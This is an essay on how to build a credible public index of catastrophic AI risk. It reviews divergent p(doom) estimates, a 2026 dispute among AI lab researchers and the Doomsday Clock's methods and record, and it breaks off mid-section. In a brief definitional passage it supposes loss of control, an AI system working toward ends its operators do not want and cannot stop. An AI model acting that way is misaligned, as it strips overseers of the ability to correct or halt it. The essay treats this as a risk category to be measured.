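# Designing a credible aggregate indicator of catastrophic AI risk

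## What a public index of AI danger is for

An index of danger, or aggregate indicator, is one published number that summarises several kinds of evidence about a hazard. It lets people who have no time to study the evidence follow whether the hazard is growing. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has set since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. Several groups have tried to build something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), but none of their numbers has become a common reference. These groups are concerned with catastrophe, meaning an event that reaches a stated threshold of harm, such as the death of a tenth of humanity or of everyone. The threshold varies widely between sources.

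Informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe currently differ by more than a factor of ten. Evan Hubinger leads the team at the AI company Anthropic that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the institute's expert panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The panel's 2050 figure should be higher than Hubinger's, because theAI catastrophe only has to kill a tenth of the world's population and 2050 is fourteen years beyond his horizon. A straight line between the panel's two dates gives roughly 0.8% by 2036, so the gap over Hubinger's period is about twelvefold or more.

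Other well-known figures disagree even more widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave an estimate of 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Outsiders have little basis for choosing between positions on AI risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes layers of argument, each a reply to the one below, and says he is far too uncertain to press any particular position on his readers. Most people will never read as much about the question as he has.

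### The September 2026 dispute

Until the autumn of 2026, this was mostly a dispute among specialists. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked in research at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the exchange that followed. Coxon said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Hubinger replied that this was correct, gave his own figure of more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said that more senior employees are generally more worried.

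Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to the Bloomberg count in Constantin (2026), *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Not every supporter gave a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought AI could go badly in several ways but did not know his probability of literal extinction, according to his post in Zeteo's collection *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

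On the other side, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, attributed the warning to "fear of data centers, fear of change". The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) also reports that his department was then moving the last of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and fighting the company in court. Other critics suspected marketing. Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon replied that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Several of the most vocal participants thus had interests that others could point to, and readers had nothing independent to check their claims against. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore the insiders but, in the same piece, called the warnings "impossible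 to validate or appraise".

The figures also changed as people repeated them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade"; Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restates this as by 2030, which cuts the horizon by more than half. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement reports this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Part of the trouble is the insiders' shorthand, p(doom), for "probability of doom". Scribner notes that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Because definitions vary, a chart from Simon Fraser University, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, carries a warning against comparing its entries directly. An index with a fixed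 definition and date would at least give journalists something stable to quote.

Some critics would prefer no number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many baseless numbers only produces another. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies evidence and expertise that nobody has, and asks company researchers to warn people in words instead. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the odds at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates them is "really just making a wild guess".

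This complaint seems right about individual guesses, since only Hubinger can reconstruct the 10% estimate. It is a weaker objection to an index. A phrase such as "serious risk" would cover both Hubinger's estimate and the expert panel's and hide the twelvefold gap between them, and Gold grants that probabilities help people compare beliefs and revise them when new information arrives. Shendruk says there is nothing to plug into the equations, but then charts monthly counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of harm or near harm. So some evidence exists, though how much of it bears on catastrophe is less clear, and it may not be much.

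### Judgements, formulas, forecasts and displays

People use "index" for several things that work differently. In an index set by judgement, a group looks at the evidence, confers and announces a reading. Restaurant inspectors, for example, eat the meals and argue about them before the guide awards its stars, and diners can't calculate the rating themselves. The Doomsday Clock is also set by judgement. A panel can respond at once to an event that nobody foresaw, but readers have to take its reading on trust.

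A composite index combines separate measurements, called inputs, using a stated formula. For the consumer price index, statisticians collect prices for a basket of goods and weight each good by its share of household spending. If food takes 20% of spending and its price rises by 10% while other prices stay the same, the index rises by 2%. The result still depends on judgement, because somebody chose the basket. Sometimes the inputs depend on judgement too. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, for example, relies heavily on analysts' scored answers to a questionnaire. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses that index to count the authoritarian states among the largest economies.

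A forecast is a probability that a defined event happens by a defined time, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. Anyone can check a year of daily rain forecasts against the days it actually rained. Nobody can check restaurant stars or price indices this way. Shendruk contrasts weather forecasting with AI because rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, while human extinction has no past cases.

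A dashboard shows several measurements side by side, with or without a combined number. A car's dashboard shows speed, fuel and engine temperature without averaging them, because a full tank doesn't make up for an overheating engine.

Real products mix these types. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) three days after Coxon's resignation. It calls AIRO a dashboard, but the headline figure is a forecast, the median of the probabilities that four leading AI models give for a catastrophe. Readers of such a page need to know which rule produced the headline figure.

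### Who would use it

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) lists reasons people make predictions: small talk, attention, reputation, and sometimes better decisions. Only better decisions would justify the work of maintaining a public index, and different users have quite different decisions to make.

Many voters are already worried about AI, so an index need not alarm them. In a Politico poll that Anadolu Agency reported in *Anket* that September, 17% of Americans called the risk of AI destroying humanity almost certain, another 20% seriously high, and a third moderate. An index could show voters whether the risk is rising or falling and how large it is. *Will AI harm humans?*, from CBS News, found that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped. Whether the present pace is slow enough is a question of degree that voters cannot answer from a bare warning. They also need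 a plain account of what a percentage means. Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Publishing a range, with a familiar risk for comparison, would help more than giving a more precise figure.

Users of the index would also want it to separate the causes of danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI, but a computer scientist commenting on the results said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

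Legislators have to decide whether a danger is large enough to justify compulsion, so they need a number they can compare with a legal threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most established frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The 272 experts in that study gave at least a 10% chance to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Their definition of catastrophe, however, included events with $100 billion of damage and no deaths, and a legislator who missed that might assume their figures measured the same thing as Hubinger's. Legislators would also want to know how much a proposed law would change the number. The companies affected would contest any rule based on it, so its derivation would have to withstand legal challenge.

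Extinction is nearly irrelevant to insurers because nobody would be left to file a claim. They need yearly frequencies and monetary losses for events that the economy would survive. If a policy pays out $1 billion, the expected yearly claim is $10 million at a 1% yearly chance and $1 million at 0.1%. An insurer that charges $1 million when the chance is actually 1% will eventually fail, and one that charges $10 million when it is 0.1% will find no customers. A newspaper can report a tenfold disagreement as a range of opinion, but that disagreement makes the policy nearly impossible to price. AIRO's forecasts for graded levels of harm, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages, are closer to what insurers could use than its headline figure.

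The laboratories are an awkward case because they would use the index, supply evidence for it and be assessed by it. VandeHei and Allen note that company staff see models not yet released to the public, so an index without the laboratories' help would lag behind events. A laboratory could use a breakdown showing which capability or missing safeguard moved the reading, and how the reading would change if the next model were stronger than expected. AIRO tries to estimate the effect of stronger models. Its four models' odds of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption of a high outcome for AI capabilities six months ahead.

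Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left the company unprepared. A single probability of AI catastrophe has the same weakness for all of these users if it comes without an account of how the catastrophe might happen.

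### Calibration, auditability and advocacy drift

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an index has given 10% to each of 200 separate events, about 20 of them should have happened. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where rain falls on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration is also hard to check for the predictions that matter most. According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague experts by tying each prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, but waiting is a poor way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Harford sees more hope in smaller losses of money or life, which people can observe and may learn from about the larger ones.

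An index is auditable if an outsider can recompute a reading and trace every change in it to evidence or to a change of method. AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6% when it launched in September. Soon afterwards, Harford reported the figure as under 5%. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% at launch, so replacing one of them could have lowered the figure. Reassuring news, or slight variation in the models' answers from one run to the next, could also have lowered it. An auditable index lets an outsider determine which of these caused the change.

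Advocacy drift is the gradual movement of an index away from the evidence and toward its keepers' cause. It can happen without dishonesty. Keepers who believe the danger is neglected may find frightening evidence slightly more persuasive each year, while those who depend on the industry may find it slightly less so. Funding is one possible source of drift. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology launched an "AI Risk Barometer" project (IST, 2025) with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The project will study policymakers' appetite for risk, among other things. This support does not make the project's findings wrong, but a sceptic will ask what would have happened to a reassuring result.

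An index can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, an index could divide this month's count of new entries in the AI Incident Database by the average monthly count for 2023 and multiply by 100. It would be fully auditable, because anyone could repeat the calculation. But volunteers submit the incidents, mostly after the press has covered them, so the index could rise because a newspaper assigned two more reporters to AI or because campaigners filed more reports. A man blackmailing a relative with AI-generated images and the theft of a design for a pathogen would each add one to the count. The index could therefore double in a year when the chance of catastrophe halved. Nobody could check its calibration until someone stated what probability a reading of 200 represents.

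A closed panel of forecasters might have an excellent record on two hundred past questions but publish none of its reasoning. If its risk estimate rose from 2% to 4% in the month that two members retired, outsiders couldn't tell whether the risk had grown or the change in membership had raised the estimate.

An audit can also miss drift in the index. Suppose the keepers publish their formula and data, and revise the formula every January, each time adding an input that happens to be rising. Every reading is reproducible and every revision is on record, but after five years the index has risen substantially just because of the choice of inputs. An outsider could detect this by running the first year's formula on the fifth year's data, provided the keepers had left the old formula public and kept collecting the old inputs.

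## How the Doomsday Clock is set and what its record shows

The Doomsday Clock has the longest record of any public danger index. It is set by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and non-profit organisation founded in Chicago in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project. The Bulletin expresses danger as the time left before midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. It has changed the reading 27 times since 1947, but has never said what probability any reading stands for.

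### Who moves the hands

When the Bulletin turned from a newsletter into a magazine in 1947, its co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the bomb project's physicists, to design the cover. According to CNN (2018), she first considered the letter U, for uranium, but the urgency in the scientists' conversations gave her the idea of a countdown. She put the minute hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", as she says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

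Page layout determined the Clock's starting value of seven minutes to midnight. An arbitrary starting value is not a problem in itself, since statisticians also set a price index to 100 in an arbitrary base year. But a price index has a rule that defines what 110 means relative to 100, and the Clock has never had a rule for comparing three minutes with seven.

For the next quarter of a century, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, alone decided the clock's setting. He was a scientist who spoke fluent Russian and helped lead the international disarmament movement. In a column reprinted by Transcend Media Service as *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, writes that Rabinowitch talked constantly with experts inside and outside governments and explained his decisions in the magazine. His first change, to three minutes to midnight, followed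 the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

Benedict writes that the Science and Security Board took over setting the Clock when Rabinowitch died in 1973. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*, a board of that name has existed only since 2008, when a vote split the old Board of Directors in two. Benedict tells Mecklin (2025), in the interview *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that the split let one board look after money and communications while the other set the Clock. Between 1973 and 2008, the people who set the Clock apparently also ran the organisation. Rabinowitch made seven of the Clock's 27 changes, three of them toward midnight. Eight of the eleven changes between his death and the split were toward midnight, as were eight of the nine since.

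Today's board consists of specialists in nuclear weapons, climate, biology and technology. It meets in June and November, CNN reports, and announces its decision in January. Members consult colleagues and a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Benedict says they follow statistics such as the number of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the air and the rate of sea-level rise, and weigh what leaders and citizens are doing about the dangers. She compares this to a doctor who reads the laboratory tests, talks to the patient and makes a diagnosis.

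No formula connects the statistics to the reading. Rachel Bronson, Benedict's successor, told The Walrus (*The Doomsday Clock*) that the reading is a judgement about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in prior years. That judgement determines which way the hands should move, but not how far. Because each reading is based on a comparison with recent years, small errors can add up over decades without anybody noticing.

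The Bulletin publishes the Clock's reading, a statement of reasons, a longer essay on each group of threats, and the names and careers of the board members. It does not publish votes, individual members' estimates, weights for the threats, a threshold for midnight, or a rule for turning a judgement into seconds. A second panel trying to check the reading could study the same world events, most of which are public, but it would have no instructions for deciding whether they amount to 85 seconds or 200.

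Even the keepers' own explanations can be hard to match to the readings. Bronson told The Walrus that the board had hoped to move the Clock back in 2017, but moved it forward because Donald Trump won the presidency and the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. The board announced that move in January 2017, but Trump did not announce the withdrawal from Paris until that June and did not leave the Iran deal until May 2018. The magazine edited the interview for length, and Bronson may have been combining events from several years. She also said that the board did not react to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 because it had already factored the rising tension into its decision in 2021. But the reading was 100 seconds in January 2020, 2021 and 2022, so the tension did not visibly change it.

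### The 27 changes

The table gives the whole series. Percentages show the change in the time remaining, and a minus sign means a move toward midnight.

| Year | Time to midnight | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 min | start | – |
| 1949 | 3 min | −4 min | −57 |
| 1953 | 2 min | −1 min | −33 |
| 1960 | 7 min | +5 min | +250 |
| 1963 | 12 min | +5 min | +71 |
| 1968 | 7 min | −5 min | −42 |
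| 1969 | 10 min | +3 min | +43 |
| 1972 | 12 min | +2 min | +20 |
| 1974 | 9 min | −3 min | −25 |
| 1980 | 7 min | −2 min | −22 |
| 1981 | 4 min | −3 min | −43 |
| 1984 | 3 min | −1 min | −25 |
| 1988 | 6 min | +3 min | +100 |
| 1990 | 10 min | +4 min | +67 |
| 1991 | 17 min | +7 min | +70 |
| 1995 | 14 min | −3 min | −18 |
| 1998 | 9 min | −5 min | −36 |
| 2002 | 7 min | −2 min | −22 |
| 2007 | 5 min | −2 min | −29 |
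| 2010 | 6 min | +1 min | +20 |
| 2012 | 5 min | −1 min | −17 |
| 2015 | 3 min | −2 min | −40 |
| 2017 | 150 s | −30 s | −17 |
| 2018 | 120 s | −30 s | −20 |
| 2020 | 100 s | −20 s | −17 |
| 2023 | 90 s | −10 s | −10 |
| 2025 | 89 s | −1 s | −1.1 |
| 2026 | 85 s | −4 s | −4.5 |

The clock has moved toward midnight nineteen times and away from it eight times. Through 1991, it had moved seven times in each direction. Since then it has moved toward midnight twelve times and away only once, in 2010, when the board cited talks on cutting nuclear arsenals and a climate agreement in Copenhagen. The clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, and closest in 2026, at 85 seconds.

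The steps have also shrunk. Every change through 2015 was at least a full minute. The next three were 30, 30 and 20 seconds, and the three after that were ten, one and four. Some of this shrinkage is to be expected if the scale is proportional. The one-minute change in 2012, the 30-second change in 2017 and the 20-second change in 2020 each removed a sixth of the remaining time, so a reader could take all three as equally bad news. But proportion doesn't explain the changes from 2023 onward, which are the smallest in the series both in seconds and as a share of the remaining time. The move from 89 to 85 seconds was four times as large as the move from 90 to 89 by either measure, but its share of the remaining time was still only about a quarter of the 2012 change's.

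The share of the Clock's fall from 17 minutes that has come since the 2015 setting depends on the scale used. It is a tenth when measured in seconds and three tenths on a logarithmic scale, where every halving is the same size. The Bulletin has not said which scale is right. It explained the one-second move of 2025 by saying that the world was already so close to the precipice that even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger. That explanation makes it hard to know what a four-second move adds.

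I suspect that the board simply ran out of room.

### Cuba, climate and the newer threats

The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 24 October the chemist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial for the Bulletin in which he wrote that "Midnight is upon us", according to the Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. The following year Rabinowitch moved the hand back to twelve minutes. Someone with only the readings would see a quiet period from 1960, followed by an improvement.

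Benedict explains that too little was known during the crisis about the standoff or how it would end. Chivers (2020), otherwise a harsh critic, accepts this in *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off*. The crisis was over within days, and the public learned only many years later that a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, had talked his fellow officers out of firing a nuclear torpedo. But the Bulletin's timeline still has no entry for 1962. Economists revise old growth figures when better data arrive, but nobody has revised the Clock's past settings in this way.

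Rabinowitch defended the Clock on more principled grounds. He meant it to show basic changes in the continuous danger of living with nuclear weapons, and wrote that it was not "a gauge to register the ups and downs of the international power struggle". By that standard, the 1963 setting of twelve minutes to midnight makes sense, because Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

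But much of the danger may come from short-term crises. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, those few days carried as much risk as forty years at a steady 1% a year. An index of background danger would miss most of that risk. The board has not kept to Rabinowitch's rule, since it moved the Clock in 2023 largely because of the war in Ukraine.

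The meaning of midnight changed in 2007, when the board formally added climate change to the threats the Clock represents. Benedict told Mecklin that convincing the board took a long time. Some members and the Chicago Tribune thought the change would dilute the message. Benedict thought the founders had worried about many technologies from the start, and Mecklin pointed out that the magazine had run a cover story on global warming in 1978. Benedict told Hanes, who wrote about the Clock for the History channel, that the change also covered nuclear energy and technologies such as synthetic biology.

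Adding a threat to an index makes the reading worse even if nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe is 1% and the keepers add a separate threat with a yearly chance of 0.5%. The total becomes just under 1.5%, so the redefinition alone raises the index by almost half. The board moved the Clock from seven minutes to five in January 2007. The timeline's entry for that year mentions North Korea's nuclear test, Iran's programme and the readiness of American and Russian missiles, but not climate change. It is unclear how much of the two-minute move came from adding climate change to the definition. A nuclear-only reading published beside the new one would have shown this.

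The nuclear analyst Stephen Schwartz concluded that readings from before 2007 can't be compared with later ones, and The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* quotes him with approval. The article also points out that a nuclear war would start at a definable moment, while climate change brings a series of worsening consequences with no obvious point to call midnight.

The Bulletin added AI and biological threats more gradually. When Mecklin joined in 2011, one of its three coverage areas was biosecurity. This later became "disruptive technologies", which he saw as an opening to write about AI. The 2018 statement discussed the misuse of information technology, and the 2020 statement called cyber-enabled information warfare a "threat multiplier". By January 2024, according to The Conversation (2024), the Bulletin was citing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats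 and AI as the main sources of risk. The series therefore has a recognisable break at 2007, followed by a gradual change in scope that is harder to correct for.

### AI in the January 2026 statement

The current reading dates from 27 January 2026. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board blames a "failure of leadership": the major powers had become more aggressive and nationalistic, and international agreements were collapsing. AI gets one paragraph of its own, about a tenth of the text. The board mentions doubts about the accuracy of language models, the spread of AI through the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces, the Trump administration's decision to revoke an executive order on AI safety, and the risk that AI will make disinformation worse. The paragraphs on biology add that AI could help someone design pathogens that people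 have no effective defence against.

A longer essay, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), gives more detail. Its most specific warning is about nuclear command and control. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise on it. The board responds that relying too heavily on a system nobody can inspect would be dangerous even with a human in charge. The essay also covers cuts in American research funding, weapons in space and the planned Golden Dome missile defence.

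Neither text discusses the danger that set off the September 2026 dispute, an AI system that its developers cannot control, and the board mostly treats AI as something that worsens other threats. The omission is a little surprising, because Mecklin edited the statement and had talked only weeks earlier about a superintelligence that might "turn us all into pets or kill us all". He also said that the Bulletin had begun a year-long AI project with significant money from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that also supports the AI Risk Barometer. Whatever influence this funding might have, the January statement does not mention extinction by AI.

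An outsider can't work out from the board's statement how much of the Doomsday Clock's reading is due to AI. Word counts don't show how much weight each threat carries, because the board gives the rise of autocracy about as much space as AI and says in the same paragraph that autocracy is not in itself an existential threat. The size of the latest move doesn't show it either, because four seconds could be the sum of one second for each of four threats, or of six seconds for nuclear weapons and two seconds of relief somewhere else. The statement also sets no upper limit on AI's contribution.

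More openness alone would not settle how much of the danger comes from AI, because some risks overlap. If AI helps a terrorist group design a virus, the added danger belongs to both AI and biology. Two careful panels could agree on every probability and still report different shares for AI because they divided the overlap differently. A board that wanted to show AI's share would first have to publish a rule for such cases. For now, readers who want a clock for AI alone have to look elsewhere, for example to the AI Safety Clock from the business school IMD.

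The Doomsday Clock has stayed at 85 seconds to midnight since January. The header of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) still showed that setting, and the Bulletin had announced no new one by early December. Bronson had said that the board reserves the right to move the hands at any time, but it did not move them in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation or the argument that followed. Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date of the next announcement.

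### Symbol or measurement

Most disputes about the Clock stem from different views of what it is. The Conversation's article accepts that the usual criticisms are accurate, but describes the Clock as a metaphor, a symbol and "for lack of a better term, a vibe". Benedict also insists that it is not a forecasting tool. If one accepts this, only some of the criticisms lose their force.

The Clock's inconsistency matters only if the Clock is treated as a measurement. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in *Enlightenment Now* that it stood further from midnight during the Cuban missile crisis than in the far calmer year 2007. Chivers finds it absurd that the reading was worse in 2020 than in 1953, just after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. The Clock also showed three minutes to midnight in both 1984 and 2015, although the world had roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s,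 according to The National Interest, and 16,000 in 2015, according to Benedict in a University of Chicago article.

Rabinowitch's distinction between crises and continuous danger answers Pinker's objection about 1962, but not the other two comparisons, which concern background danger in each of the years compared. The Bulletin could correctly reply that the later readings cover more threats, but that would concede Schwartz's point that the numbers are not comparable. It cannot concede this and also announce, as it did in 2020, that the world was more dangerous than ever, "even at the height of the Cold War". The Bulletin invites comparison with past readings nearly every time it sets a record, so calling the Clock a mere symbol does not exempt it from that comparison.

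In *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, Ball (2023) makes a similar complaint about method, asking where the formal methodology is and whether anyone has peer-reviewed it. Alex Barasch, writing in Slate in 2018, criticised the Bulletin for neither explaining its method nor trying to quantify it. A symbol needs no peer review, but Benedict told Mecklin that the Clock takes its authority from the scientific community, and many readers will assume that scientists arrived at 85 seconds the way they arrive at other numbers. The Bulletin could easily correct this by printing beside each reading that it is a panel's opinion and has no unit.

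Political slant would damage the Clock. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) attributes the forward moves to an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events". Benedict answers that human survival is not a partisan cause, and that the hand had moved back almost as often as forward, under presidents of both parties. As of 2015 it had moved back eight times and forward thirteen, so "almost as often" overstated the balance. But the record does not show a simple party bias. Six of the eight backward moves came under Republican presidents. Of the twelve forward moves since 1991, seven came under Republicans and five under Democrats, and the board announced two of the seven within days of a Trump inauguration.

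A fairer test is whether the board treats similar events alike. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* repeats a Heritage observation that the Clock did not move in 2016, when North Korea tested two nuclear devices under President Obama. The board had moved it forward by two minutes after a single North Korean test under President Bush. The contrast suggests partisanship, but the earlier move coincided with the addition of climate change to the threats the board considers, and the board did move the Clock by 30 seconds in January 2017. Because the board publishes no weights, neither side can prove its case. The board may also hold back criticism to avoid looking partisan. The nuclear expert Joseph Cirincione predicted that it would avoid discussing Trump's mental fitness for this reason, and 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight.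 Does Anyone Care?* (2026) reports that it did avoid the subject.

Combining several threats in one number is open to criticism even if the Clock is only a symbol. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in 2016 that a "grab bag of threats" can paralyze people, whereas they often succeed at smaller tasks such as preventing the accidental detonation of a weapon. Benedict calls ranking the threats pointless, like arguing in a burning house over whether smoke or a falling timber is the worse way to die. But people trying to reduce the danger need to know where it comes from, and the number doesn't show that. The 2026 statement partly makes up for this by listing four actions, two of which concern AI, though people who see only the number on the news miss the list.

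Critics also object that the Clock signals permanent alarm. Ball notes that it has never been earlier than 17 minutes to midnight, which he likens to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. That comparison is about right if the scale is a full day, but the original drawing had only four dots, marking the last quarter of an hour. Barasch thought that keeping humanity on constant high alert helps neither policy nor science. *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018), an essay reprinted by Scientific American, argues that a clock implies inevitable disaster and so breeds fatalism. Cirincione wants to keep the Clock but worries about what a move from 89 to 75 seconds would mean to anyone.

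The Clock's keepers defend it by pointing to the attention it attracts. Changes to the Clock received little publicity until the late 1990s. The Bulletin held its first press conference about one in 1998, and Benedict set out to use the Clock more intensively as a "communications instrument". More than 2,000 outlets covered the 2015 move. Benedict told Mecklin that people make fun of the Clock but pay attention to it, "and that's the main thing". Alexandra Bell, Benedict's second successor, doubts that a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people, and Cirincione says that no alternative tried so far has come close.

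They are surely right about the Clock's reach, but it is much less clear whether the attention does any good. Benedict credits national leaders with heeding warnings during the Cold War, but she doesn't show that the Clock was among those warnings. The critics who blame it for fatalism don't measure that effect either. The publicity has also made it harder to leave the Clock unchanged without explanation. Rabinowitch could leave the hand alone from 1953 to 1960 without having to explain himself to reporters. When today's board left it at 90 seconds to midnight in January 2024, Bronson felt obliged to say that this did not mean the world was stable.

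## What the number should measure

A public index of AI danger needs a unit, which the Doomsday Clock has never had. One candidate is the yearly hazard of a catastrophe, meaning the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Others are the cumulative probability by a certain date, the expected loss, the distance to a dangerous capability, and the change since a base year. Before choosing, the people who maintain the index have to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe, what part AI must play in it, and what period the figure covers.

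### Harm, cause and period

Published thresholds of harm vary widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at about a billion deaths and treats extinction separately. Turchin and Denkenberger assume any global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction. At that minimum, the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would imply a 0.02% risk of extinction.

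Estimates also depend on whether the question names a cause. Fortune (2026) describes a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question named humanity losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number.

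An index should separate at least three causes, because their remedies differ. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to build a pathogen. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system fails at its job, as when an AI controller misjudges the load on a power grid. In loss of control, the system may work very well, but toward something its operators do not want and cannot stop. Chin lists identity checks on customers as a remedy for misuse, and analysis of past failures as a remedy for accidents.

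Misuse needs the most careful rule about AI's role. Suppose a group releases an engineered virus after using a chatbot to summarise some papers. If any use of AI counts, nearly every future attack will count as an AI catastrophe, because almost everyone will be using AI for something. A stricter rule would count the attack only if it would probably have failed without AI. The keepers should name in advance the person or panel who will judge that after the event.

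Gradual harms raise the question of how quickly the damage must occur. In the comments on Turchin and Denkenberger's online summary of their paper, a reader asked how global warming fits in. One of the two replied that a global catastrophe should be more like a one-time event, since otherwise cancer would qualify. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, which over eighty years equals a tenth of today's population. Another commenter suggested excluding climate change itself and counting the sudden events it might cause, such as worldwide famine.

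A gradual harm can therefore have a threshold if the definition limits the time in which the deaths must occur, for example 800 million more deaths than expected within five years. This doesn't work for what Chin calls gradual loss of control, in which governments and companies hand over one decision after another to AI systems. There may be no deaths to count and no date on which control was lost. The keepers could pick a marker, such as a major government being unable to switch off systems it depends on, but people would argue about whether it had been reached. It seems better to track that danger in a separate display than to express it as a probability.

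### What Amodei said

Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" fails all of these rules. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave it at a conference that September, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, and put the other 75% on things going "really, really well". He did not mention extinction, a number of deaths or a date.

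The article explains p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, so reporting Amodei's figure as the probability of extinction combines the interviewer's question with his answer. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a "society-ending disaster", while Scribner gives Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". His two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future, so he was probably conveying an attitude rather than dividing the future into defined events.

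Two years earlier he had put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). An index that recorded both statements would show the risk rising, but the different wording could explain the increase just as well.

### Yearly hazard and cumulative probability

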